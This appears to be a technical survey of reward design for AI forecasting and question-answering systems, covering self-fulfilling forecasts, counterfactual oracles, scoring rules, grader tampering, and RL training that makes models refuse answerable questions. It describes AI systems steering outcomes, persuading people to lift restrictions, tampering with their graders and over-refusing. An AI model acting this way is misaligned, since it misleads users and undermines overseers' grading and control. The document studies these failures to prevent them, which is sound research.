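Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two systems' answers to question $i$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Always saying "yes" now earns 1 − 1 = 0.

Suppose the true answer is "yes" half the time, and each system's honest answer is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. On the same question, both are right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. On different questions, they agree half the time by chance. The average reward for honesty is 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. If one system is honest, the other can't increase its average reward by ignoring its own evidence, so neither gains by changing its strategy.

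The method assumes that the systems' errors are independent. Suppose both systems have also learned the same popular misconceptions and know what most websites say about each question, and that the websites are right 70% of the time and say "yes" half the time. If both systems repeat the websites' answer, they always agree on the same question and earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average. That is almost three times the reward for honesty, although their answers are less accurate.

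This is a serious problem for language models, which often learn from the same text. Copies of a single model are even less independent. Gupta and Joshi describe a majority-answer reward that relies on agreement between one model's attempts, and it grew less accurate during a long training run. Peer prediction would remove the benefit of giving the same answer to every question, but not the benefit of a shared mistake. In the vault example, two human simulators that model the judge in the same way would agree on every question, including whether a stolen diamond was still in the room.

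## Answers that change what they describe

A developer can grade a forecast without a judge by waiting to see what happens. But if people read the forecast first and act on it, they can change the outcome that determines its reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which an oracle predicts a company's profit, and investors and customers react to the prediction. If the profit would have been $u$ without any prediction and the oracle publishes $o$, the actual profit is

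$$0.7u + 0.6o.$$

Suppose $u$ is 6. Publishing 6 leads to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so a prediction that would have been right if kept secret is wrong once people read it. Publishing 7.8 leads to a profit of 8.88. The only accurate published prediction solves $o = 4.2 + 0.6o$, which gives 10.5. If the reward depends on accuracy, the optimal policy is to publish 10.5, which makes the profit 75% higher than it would have been without the oracle.

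A self-fulfilling answer can also do harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a trusted forecast of bankruptcy that comes true because it drives investors away.

Sometimes several different forecasts would each come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the newspaper publishes a probability $c$, the actual probability becomes

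$$f(c) = c - 1.5\,(c-0.1)(c-0.6)(c-0.9).$$

The table applies the Brier loss, the squared-error penalty for stated probabilities, to this formula.

| Published probability of a run | Actual probability | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once published. The Brier loss is the same for 10% and 90%, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second probably destroys it. The forecast with the lowest loss is 100%, which is both inaccurate and the worst for the bank. Its loss is low because the Brier loss includes the term $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the actual probability, and this term is small when the outcome is nearly certain. A forecast normally can't affect that term, but here publishing the forecast changes $p$.

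### What the arrows mean

Everitt and colleagues analyse these cases with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. Their diagram of a question-answering system includes the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. An arrow runs from the question to the answer because the system sees the question before it answers. Another runs from the answer to the world because people read the answer and act on it. Arrows run from the question, the answer and the world to the reward because the grader checks whether the answer to that question matches what happened.

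The arrow from the world to the reward means that the system could earn more if the world were different, and the arrow from the answer to the world means that its answer can change the world. Together, they make it possible for the system to earn more by influencing events. Whether it can do so depends on the question. For example, an answer about the date of the next eclipse can't change when the eclipse happens.

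*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with ordinary supervised learning, where a system learns from questions whose correct answers don't depend on the answers it gives. The diagram for supervised learning has no arrow from the system's answer to the world, so training can't reward influence. After training, the system still answers as if it had no influence, even if people act on what it says. But if the developer keeps training a stock forecaster on prices that its published forecasts have moved, the diagram must include that arrow again.

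In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) lists other ways a system might come to exploit its influence. For example, it might search possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score, or competition might favour the forecasters with the best records, including those who had influenced the outcomes.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" is designed to answer as if nobody would read what it wrote. It works as follows:

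1. Someone asks about a quantity $F$, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives an answer $o$.
2. A random process decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, and it happens only occasionally.
3. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of $F$ and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule, $S(F, o)$.
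4. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and is switched off. People read the answer only after that.

If $E$ stands for an erasure, the expected reward is

$$P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E].$$

The probability $P(E)$ scales the reward for every answer equally, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. The expectation covers only cases where nobody reads the answer, so $F$ can't depend on the answer. The optimal answer is therefore the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody reads it. In the company example, this is 6.

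In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, reading the answer removes the arrows to the reward, and hiding it removes the arrow from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has both a reason to influence the world and a way to do so. This also protects against an answer that would persuade people to lift the oracle's restrictions, because by the time they read it, the oracle can no longer receive any reward.

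The oracle must not be able to tell in advance whether its answer will be hidden. If it could, it would have no incentive to answer well when people were going to read the answer, since every answer they read gets a reward of 0.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. These profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody read the predictions. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them. Its error on these hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. By their formula, publishing the undisturbed profit $u$ leads to an actual profit of $1.3u$. If the companies come up equally often, the mean squared error on published predictions is about 19, or a typical error of about 4.4.

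The experiment confirms what the oracle learns to predict, but it is weak evidence about safety. The network only learned to match recorded profits, so it had no opportunity to learn that it could influence them. The case for safety depends on the argument about rewards.

#### What the design costs

The published errors in the experiment are a drawback of the design, because its answers describe what would happen if nobody read them. How much this matters depends on the question. It matters little to a private investor whose trades barely affect the market. For warnings, the counterfactual answer may even be the useful one. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prevent from coming true.

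Training is also slow, because only answers that users never see earn a reward. With an erasure probability of 1%, it takes about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 rewarded answers.

The truth must also become known even when nobody reads the answer. To ask whether a medical treatment works, the developer has to make sure someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Otherwise the automatic system has no result to grade the answer against.

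Users can also undermine the design by asking a backup oracle whenever the main oracle's answer is hidden. Suppose the backup predicts a profit of 6 and people read that prediction. The actual profit is then 7.8, so the main oracle learns to predict 7.8. Its answers now describe what happens when people read the backup's prediction, which is no longer what the users wanted to know.

Holtman proposes a version that needs no real erasures. The oracle learns a model of the world, uses it to predict what would happen if people saw a blank screen, and displays that prediction. But if the screen is never really blank, the oracle has no direct evidence of what people do when it is. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people saw an answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them as little as a blank screen. Asking a backup oracle would still cause problems.

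### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, has to choose each answer from a fixed list, and people always read the answer. The list might contain only "yes" and "no", or every message shorter than the developer's estimate of the shortest dangerous one.

An answer chosen from a short list can still be self-fulfilling, since naming a bank can be enough to start a run on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't change when an answer is announced. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

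Rewarding an oracle for only one question stops it from spreading a dangerous message over several answers, but using several oracles can bring the problem back. Suppose the developer thinks any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs 10 bits. Two oracles could each supply 5 of them. This is safe if the developer can check and reward one half before asking for the other. But if neither half can be graded until both are in, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both could benefit when people read it.

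Because people do read the answers, this design can handle questions that the counterfactual oracle can't. Suppose a funder asks which of several research projects is most promising. The funder can pay for the project the oracle names and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The funder can judge this subjectively, but the oracle then has an incentive to choose a project that will impress the funder, even if it isn't the most promising.

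### Scoring rules for forecasts that affect the outcome

A developer might hope to avoid these restrictions by finding a better score. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies a yes-or-no event that would have probability $p$ without a forecast. Publishing a forecast $c$ moves the probability a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $c$, so it becomes

$$\alpha c + (1-\alpha)p.$$

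An honest forecast of $p$ leaves the probability unchanged and is accurate. But under the Brier loss, when $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the best forecast is

$$p + \frac{\alpha(2p-1)}{2-4\alpha},$$

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. With $p = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the best forecast is about 77%, while the actual probability becomes 71%. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the best forecast is 100% and the actual probability becomes 82%.

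A small exaggeration lowers the average Brier loss because overstating the probability by 0.01 adds a penalty proportional to 0.01², while making the outcome more predictable reduces the loss by an amount proportional to 0.01. The total reduction can still be small. When $\alpha = 0.2$, the best forecast lowers the average loss only from 0.210 to 0.207, so an imperfectly trained system might not learn to exaggerate.

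The direction of the distortion depends on how people react. Chan also considers an election in which a very confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. Extreme forecasts then make the result less predictable, so the highest-scoring forecast understates the favourite's true chance of winning.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that choosing another proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. For every strictly proper rule, they construct a case in which exactly one forecast would be accurate once published, but another earns a higher expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never exactly accurate, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

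The best forecast is also provably close to accurate when it has little influence on the outcome. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier loss, if changing the forecast by one percentage point changes the actual probability by at most $\alpha$ points, the best forecast is off by at most $\alpha/2$.

For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the developer likes. But it penalizes a mistake near some probabilities far more than the same mistake near others, so a model trained with it might learn to forecast well only where the penalties are large. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every pattern of influence of a given strength.

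To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five outcomes and randomly chosen patterns of influence. Over 948 cases, the average distance between the best forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The patterns were artificial, so the result shows only that large errors are possible in simple cases.

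#### Accurate forecasts without steering

Another approach is to have the system treat the outcome as fixed when it chooses a forecast. It publishes a forecast, observes the result, updates the forecast to match, and repeats. In the company example, the forecasts would be 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53, approaching 10.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such procedures lead to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions, and that the system doesn't choose among accurate forecasts to raise its score.

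But the result then depends on where the process starts. In the bank example, any starting forecast below 60% eventually leads to 10%, and any above 60% leads to 90%. The system has no incentive to cause a run, but an unlucky starting forecast could still lead to one.

Chan considers auditing the forecaster and penalizing it more the further its forecast is from $p$. Adding this penalty to the Brier loss reduces exaggeration, but no finite penalty eliminates it. The approach that works in the model gives the forecaster a fixed reward whatever happens and uses only the audit to encourage honesty. But the auditor would need a way to tell how far the forecast was from $p$, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

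#### Forecasts for each possible decision

Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of officials who impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%. If an outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it, every forecast above 50% is too high and every other forecast is too low.

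The system can avoid this by giving a separate forecast for each decision, such as an outbreak without distancing and no outbreak with it. Both forecasts stay correct whatever the officials do. This method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. Hudson notes that the decisions have to be specific enough, because a forecast about a restaurant could still influence which dish the diner orders there.

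Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that conditional forecasts create a new problem, because the system can influence which decision people make. Suppose a hospital can give treatment A, with a 50% chance of recovery, or treatment B, with a 25% chance. It chooses the treatment with the better forecast and scores the system on the result. If the system forecasts honestly, the hospital chooses A and the average Brier loss is 0.25. If the system falsely forecasts a 20% chance for A, the hospital chooses B and the loss falls to about 0.19. The false forecast is never tested, because nobody receives A.

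Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this for every way in which forecasts might affect decisions. The possible remedies change what the score measures or how the hospital collects results:

- **Reward good results.** The hospital could give 1 point for a recovery plus a smaller reward for accuracy, such as 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss). Honesty then earns 0.65 on average and hiding the better treatment earns 0.41. The accuracy reward can never add more than 0.2, so it can't outweigh the 0.25 difference between the treatments. The hospital has to know roughly how large that difference is and has to put a number on the value of each outcome.
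- **Remove the reward for predictability.** The hospital could estimate how uncertain each outcome is and subtract this from the Brier loss, leaving only the error in the forecast. Boeken and colleagues give an estimate that is correct on average with as few as two results for each treatment used. A hospital can collect these, but a bank run can't be repeated under the same forecast. Even if it could, forecasts of 10% and 90% would score equally well.
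- **Try every option sometimes.** If the hospital chooses treatments partly at random and gives more weight to the results of rarely chosen ones, the system has to forecast all of them honestly. Some patients then receive the worse treatment.

Hudson's solution is to have two or more systems compete. Each system's reward is its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so a more predictable outcome gives none of them an advantage. For each treatment, the hospital uses the most favourable forecast it receives. Suppose two systems both forecast a 20% chance for A, so the hospital chooses B and both get a reward of 0. If one switches to the true 50%, the hospital chooses A. That system's average loss is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest system gains 0.09.

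Hudson proves that, among rules that don't require the developer to rank the outcomes, only this kind of competition guarantees the best decision and honest forecasts for it. The proof assumes all the systems know the true probabilities. It also depends on each system being able to gain by giving a different forecast from the others, since two copies that always gave identical forecasts would both score 0 whatever they forecast.

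In Hudson's simulations, with eight actions and eight outcomes, a model trained without competition at first became more accurate across all the actions, but then its accuracy fell sharply and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and the user's results continued to improve. Competition also reduced steering that a model had already learned. The simulations used toy environments with randomly generated probabilities, so they don't show whether the method works for real decisions.

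### Influence on the grading

An answer may also be able to change the process that grades it. In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues point out that the program that calculates the reward is part of the world. Their diagram represents this with an arrow from the state of the world to the reward function. A system can then earn more reward by changing how the program scores it, without giving better answers.

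An answer that changes the grader differs from one that exploits a fixed flaw in it, because the change can also affect later rewards. Suppose a system earns one point per correct answer and has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Answering normally earns 60 points on average. If one response would earn nothing itself but make the grading program accept everything afterwards, giving it first would earn 99 points in total. If each answer's reward depends only on its own grade, as in the low-bandwidth oracle, that response loses 0.6 points on average and gains nothing. This restriction doesn't help if a response can change its own grade.

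Hiding answers from people doesn't solve this either. After an erasure, the counterfactual oracle's answer still goes to the automatic grader, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's safety argument assumes that the oracle can't manipulate that grader. This may be hard to guarantee. Everitt and colleagues cite a demonstration that certain moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code, which an AI player could in principle use to change its own reward. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in an attack during a test seemed mainly focused on how the test scored them.

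One proposed remedy has the system predict the consequences of each possible answer and evaluate them with its current reward function. An answer that would make the grader more lenient then gets no credit for the resulting higher scores. But this works only for a system that plans in this way and contains the reward function. If a training program supplies the reward from outside, it updates the system using the altered grader's scores, which makes the tampering answer more likely.

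## What training does with the reward

Even with a perfect grader, training may not produce the optimal policy. Training starts with a model that already favors some responses, usually penalizes it for moving away from its initial behavior, and adjusts it in small steps based on the responses it samples. The result therefore depends on the starting model and which responses happen to be sampled, as well as on the reward.

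### How far the KL penalty lets a model move

Suppose $\pi_0(y)$ is the model's starting probability of giving answer $y$, and $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. For a single question, training then maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\bar R(y) - \tau \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The best policy is the one already used to explain why a model may rarely learn to abstain:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\bar R(y)/\tau}}{Z},$$

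where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for $\bar R(y)$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

$$\tau \ln Z - \tau \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so no other policy does better.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, any other answer earns 0, and the model starts out answering correctly 1% of the time. The best policy answers correctly about 7% of the time with $\tau = 0.5$ and more than 99% of the time with $\tau = 0.1$. If the correct answer instead starts at one in a million, the best policy with $\tau = 0.1$ gives it only about 2% of the time. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

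For the choice between answering and abstaining, the formula has a simpler form. Let $m = p - \lambda(1-p)$ be the expected score for answering, and let $v_0$ be the starting log-odds of answering, meaning the logarithm of the probability of answering divided by the probability of abstaining. The best policy has log-odds of

$$v_0 + \frac{m}{\tau}.$$

Suppose a model starts out answering 88% of the time, the error penalty is 4.5, and $\tau = 0.1$. If the model's answer has a 90% chance of being correct, $m$ is 0.45 and the best policy answers more than 99% of the time, as the developer wanted. If the chance is 20%, $m$ is −3.4 and the best policy practically always abstains, which the developer also wanted.

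### How an error penalty can silence a model

Training would reach that policy if the model had a separate adjustable number for every question. Real models share parameters between questions, and in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), Che, Yuan and colleagues prove that the same rewards can then drive a model to refuse everything. Their proof requires three conditions:

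1. Answering every training question would lose points on average.
2. The same few parameters control the decision to answer on all questions, using an internal signal that can only vary within fixed limits.
3. Refusing is an action that the model can choose during training.

The first condition is easy to meet by accident. Suppose the model has a 25% chance of being right on 80% of the training questions and a 95% chance on the rest. Its average chance is 39%, far below the 82% threshold for answering under a penalty of 4.5. Answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question. Answering only the easy fifth would gain 0.15 points per question, averaged over all the questions, so never answering isn't the optimal policy.

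Early in training, though, most of the pressure comes from the hard questions, and it pushes towards answering less. Because the questions share parameters, the model also answers fewer easy ones. It could in principle correct this later, but by then the updates have become too small. If $a$ is the probability of answering and $v$ its log-odds, the update to $v$ is proportional to

$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[m - \tau(v - v_0)\bigr].$$

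The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, and the second comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour. The factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. So as the model answers less and less often, the reward for answering easy questions and the KL penalty both have less effect. A model that almost never answers also almost never samples an answer that would earn a point.

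The KL penalty is unlikely to prevent total refusal, because the penalty for refusing everything is small. If the model started out answering with probability $a_0$, the penalty for never answering is $\tau\ln\frac{1}{1-a_0}$. With $\tau = 0.01$, that is 0.02 points for a model that started at 88% and 0.07 for one that started at 99.9%. Swapping the two policies in the KL penalty, which standard training doesn't do, would make the penalty grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero, and this would keep the model answering some of the time.

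A developer watching the average reward would see it rise from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress. In theory, the model eventually starts answering more often again, because its few remaining answers shift towards easy questions until answering gets a higher average reward than not answering. Che and colleagues find that this can take far longer than any realistic training run.

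#### The experiments

In the first simulation, a model faced questions that it could answer correctly either 90% or 20% of the time. With a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers and a good internal signal of which type each question was, the optimal policy answered 47% of the questions, but the trained policy answered none when it always took its more likely option. With a penalty of 1, answering everything gained points on average, and the trained policy did not collapse into answering nothing.

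They then trained Qwen2.5 models on short factual questions. Four fifths were questions the model got right 15–35% of the time, and one fifth were questions it got right at least 90% of the time. Each response had to begin with one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so the researchers could measure the exact probability that the model would answer.

In all three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability that the model would answer an easy question, measured on 500 new ones, fell from 1.000 to below 0.008 within ten training steps. The model still knew the answers, since it was right 94–97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer. In paired runs, they removed the reward updates from the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is good evidence that the updates from the hard questions made the model stop answering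 the easy ones.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The model almost never answered for about 6,000 steps, then recovered unevenly, ending with an average probability of answering of 0.65. The smaller model did not recover in 8,000 steps.

Che and colleagues built their training mixtures to meet the first condition, and both models come from the same family. They haven't tested refusals that a model writes in its own words, which is how chatbots normally refuse. Their theory does not fully cover an ordinary language model, whose parameters produce both the decision to answer and the answer. For such models, the evidence comes only from these few runs.

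### When group normalisation erases the penalty

Those runs used a method that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same question. GRPO makes a similar comparison, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. This division, called group normalisation, can cancel the effect of the developer's choice of penalty.

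Suppose the model refuses in seven of eight sampled responses and answers in the eighth, earning $r$. The average reward is $r/8$ and the standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt{7}/8$, so the normalised reward for the answer is

$$\frac{r - r/8}{|r|\sqrt{7}/8} = \pm\sqrt{7} \approx \pm 2.6.$$

A correct answer gets 2.6 and a wrong one gets −2.6, whether the developer set the penalty at 1, 4.5 or 100. Every penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct, the average push towards answering is proportional to $2p - 1$, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.5. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold for answering should be 0.82, but it drops to 0.5. Training then encourages the model to answer questions where $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.82, even though refusing them scores better under the developer's rule.

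This happens only when answers are rarer than about one per group. When they are more common, the average update still points in the direction the developer intended. On a question with $p = 0.7$, training therefore raises a very low answering rate and lowers a high one, and the rate settles at a level that depends mainly on group size. Discarding groups in which every response earned the same reward, a common shortcut used in the algorithm DAPO, doesn't fix this, because the average effect of each sampled response stays the same.

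Che and colleagues confirmed the effective penalty of 1 by exact calculation and in runs that trained only a four-parameter decision rule on top of an unchanged language model. Below about one answer per group, penalties of 4 and 9 had the same effect. The researchers did not test the effective penalty by training a whole model with GRPO.

#### Overconfident forecasts

Dividing by the spread of the rewards also distorts stated probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast yes-or-no outcomes with the logarithmic score, which is proper and so should favour honesty. Their first task had twenty question categories, each with its own true probability of "yes". With GRPO, the model learned to state 1% whenever the true probability was below a half and 99% whenever it was above. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed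 only the division.

They found the same problem when they trained Qwen3-4B on results from biology experiments. The model had to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect some feature of a cell. Its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The model's forecasts fell on the correct side of 50% about equally often, 67% of the time with the division and 68% without, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

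To see the cause, suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model samples two forecasts, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores 0.25 points more. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores 1.10 points less. On average, the 70% forecast is slightly better, by 0.02 points. But with only two responses, normalisation gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between them. The 90% forecast then gets +1 four times in five and −1 otherwise, so training favours it. Further updates push the forecasts still higher.

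The problem arises because both forecasts face the same outcome, so the division shrinks the rare, large losses more than the common, small gains. If each response contains its own answer, a group can include right and wrong answers, and the division scales the rewards for both equally. Che and colleagues expect little distortion in that case when the group is large, but they still recommend dropping the division. Bereket and Leskovec also got good calibration from two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, neither of which divides by the group's standard deviation.

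### Training confidence and abstaining later

Che and colleagues' main remedy is to remove refusal from training, so the model has to answer every question and report its confidence. The reward combines a point for correctness with a proper scoring rule for the confidence. A program replaces low-confidence answers with "I don't know", but only when people use the model. Every training response therefore contains an answer that the grader can score, and the model can't stop learning by refusing to answer.

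This closely resembles Damani and colleagues' method of rewarding correctness minus the Brier loss. The difference is that Che and colleagues want correctness to count for strictly more than the Brier loss. If a correct answer earns $\alpha$, an honest model with correctness probability $p$ earns

$$\alpha p - p(1-p).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this equals $p^2$, so raising $p$ from 0 to 0.1 on a question the model always gets wrong adds 0.01 points. With $\alpha = 2$, the value they used, it adds 0.11. Tan and colleagues accept equal weights because their conditions concern which policy is optimal, whereas the extra weight affects how quickly a model learns to answer questions it almost always gets wrong. Damani and colleagues' models kept nearly all their accuracy with equal weights, so the extra weight may not always be necessary.

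A developer who cares about only one confidence threshold might stop scoring confidence below it. In Che and colleagues' simulations, this brought back a region where training doesn't change the model. With a threshold of 0.75, the stated confidence ended up at 0.7499.

The new method raised the share of easy questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer in use from 47% to about 80%. The model could answer more than 90% of those questions correctly, so this result is well short of optimal. In a single run with the larger model, the share reached 98%. The researchers used a small added component to read confidence from the model's internal state. They did not test confidence that the model writes out, although Damani and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can learn to write it.

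### Why other abstention rewards have worked

TruthRL's three-valued reward halved a model's errors without making it refuse every question. Che and colleagues give two reasons why this result fits their theory. TruthRL already used a penalty of 1, so an effective penalty of 1 changed nothing. Answering every question may also have gained points on average, which seems likely because the version of the model trained to always answer got about 60% of the test questions right.

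Jha and colleagues' results on medical questions fit this pattern less closely. At the highest reward for abstaining, both models were too inaccurate for answering to score as well as abstaining on average, but only Granite stopped answering. Training can make a model stop answering under these conditions, but it doesn't always.

#### Adjusting the reward as the model learns

*KARL* describes the collapse at the level of single groups. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and refusals but no correct answers. With a three-valued reward, every such group makes refusals more likely, so the model may stop answering before it has learned to answer well. In one test with a fixed three-valued reward, the model refused every question when trained on batches of 64, while its accuracy fell less severely with batches of 128 and 256.

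The proposed remedy is a reward that depends on the whole group of responses sampled for a question. If at least one is correct, correct answers get 1 and both errors and refusals get −1. If none is correct, refusals get 1 and errors get −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use the plain 1-and-0 rule so that the model learns as many answers as it can. In the second stage, all questions use the group-dependent reward.

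Always refusing is optimal under this reward, even on questions the model could answer. If every sampled response is a refusal, none is correct, so each refusal earns the maximum reward of 1. Training with GRPO doesn't push the model directly toward this policy because GRPO only compares responses within a group, and in any group with a correct answer, a refusal earns less than that answer.

The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The score at a penalty of 1 is calculated from the other columns.

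| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama, 1-and-0 rule | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| Llama, fixed 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama, *KARL* | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, 1-and-0 rule | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −26.0 |
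| Qwen, fixed 1, 0 and −1 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, *KARL* | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

*KARL* gives more correct answers than the fixed reward, but also more wrong ones. For Llama, it scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1.5. For Qwen, the penalty must be below about 0.75, so a user who sets it at 1 would be better off with the fixed reward. The paper ranks its own method higher using a reliability score that puts less weight on errors when a model abstains often.

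The model must also still refuse some questions after the first stage, so that the second stage has refusals to reinforce. When all the first-stage questions used the 1-and-0 rule, Llama stopped refusing altogether and never started again.

#### Abstaining after a search

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. When refusing earned 0.05, a model that began this training without practice at searching refused 99.9% of the time. To maximize its expected reward, it should have refused only when its chance of answering correctly was below 5%.

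Searching takes many steps that an unpractised model often gets wrong, while refusing takes only one. Group normalisation probably favoured refusing even more. If seven responses in a group are wrong and one is a refusal, the refusal's normalised reward is 2.6 whether its raw reward was 0.05 or 0.8.

Giving the model 5,000 examples of successful searches before training prevented the collapse. Zhang and colleagues also tried setting the refusal reward separately for each question. They first measured the model's success rate $p$ on the question, raising any rate below 5% to 5%, and then set the reward at

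$$1 - p^\gamma.$$

They call $\gamma$ the "courage" factor. With $\gamma = 1$, answering beats refusing when $p$ is above 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the setting that worked best, the threshold falls to about 0.25. During training, a program also lowers the reward if the model refuses more often than these success rates predict, and raises it if the model refuses less often.

| Starting point | Reward for refusing | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
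|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search practice | 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| No search practice | 0.05 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| No search practice | Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| 5,000 examples | 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 examples | 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| 5,000 examples | Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

After the examples, the adjusted reward gave about four more correct answers per hundred than a fixed reward of 0.2, with nearly the same number of errors. The model without search practice needed the adjusted reward to work at all. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of task.

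The starting point mattered just as much when Zhang and colleagues mixed in unanswerable questions and kept a two-valued reward. When these made up 30% of the mix, the unpractised model refused 52% of the test questions and the practised one refused 2%. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a reward based on what the model already knows could teach it to refuse more often on subjects poorly covered in its training data, such as minority cultures.

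### Is reward the model's goal?

A model can give highly rewarded answers without having reward as its goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning of the kind used on language models generally doesn't give systems that goal. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A question-answering system that was a reward optimizer would rather edit its recorded score than give a correct answer that nobody scored.

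Turner argues that, in training, a higher reward strengthens whatever computation produced the response. If a model recalls from an encyclopedia that a bridge opened in 1931 and earns a point, the update strengthens that kind of recall. The update doesn't require the model to represent the reward.

Several dispositions can earn the same reward, as the two reporters in the diamond example did. One model might recall facts, another might predict what the grader accepts, and a third might pursue reward itself. If the grader is right about every training question, all three could give the same answers. Which disposition training produces depends on what the model was already inclined to do, and we can't determine it from the optimal policy.

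The discussion post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. AlphaZero, for example, searches ahead for moves that it predicts will lead to a win. Such a system uses its objective when it acts, much as AskMSR used its stated utility to choose searches. Turner's essay now has a note limiting its claims to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy without this kind of planning. The note removes some of the disagreement, though gwern thinks that language models do optimise reward.

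Part of the dispute is about what "goal" means. *Two notions of a goal* separates the states that an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that guides its learning. A chatbot whose parameters no longer change still acts, but it no longer learns from a measure of success. A system that keeps learning while in use does both, so an observer would find it harder to tell which kind of goal explains its behavior.

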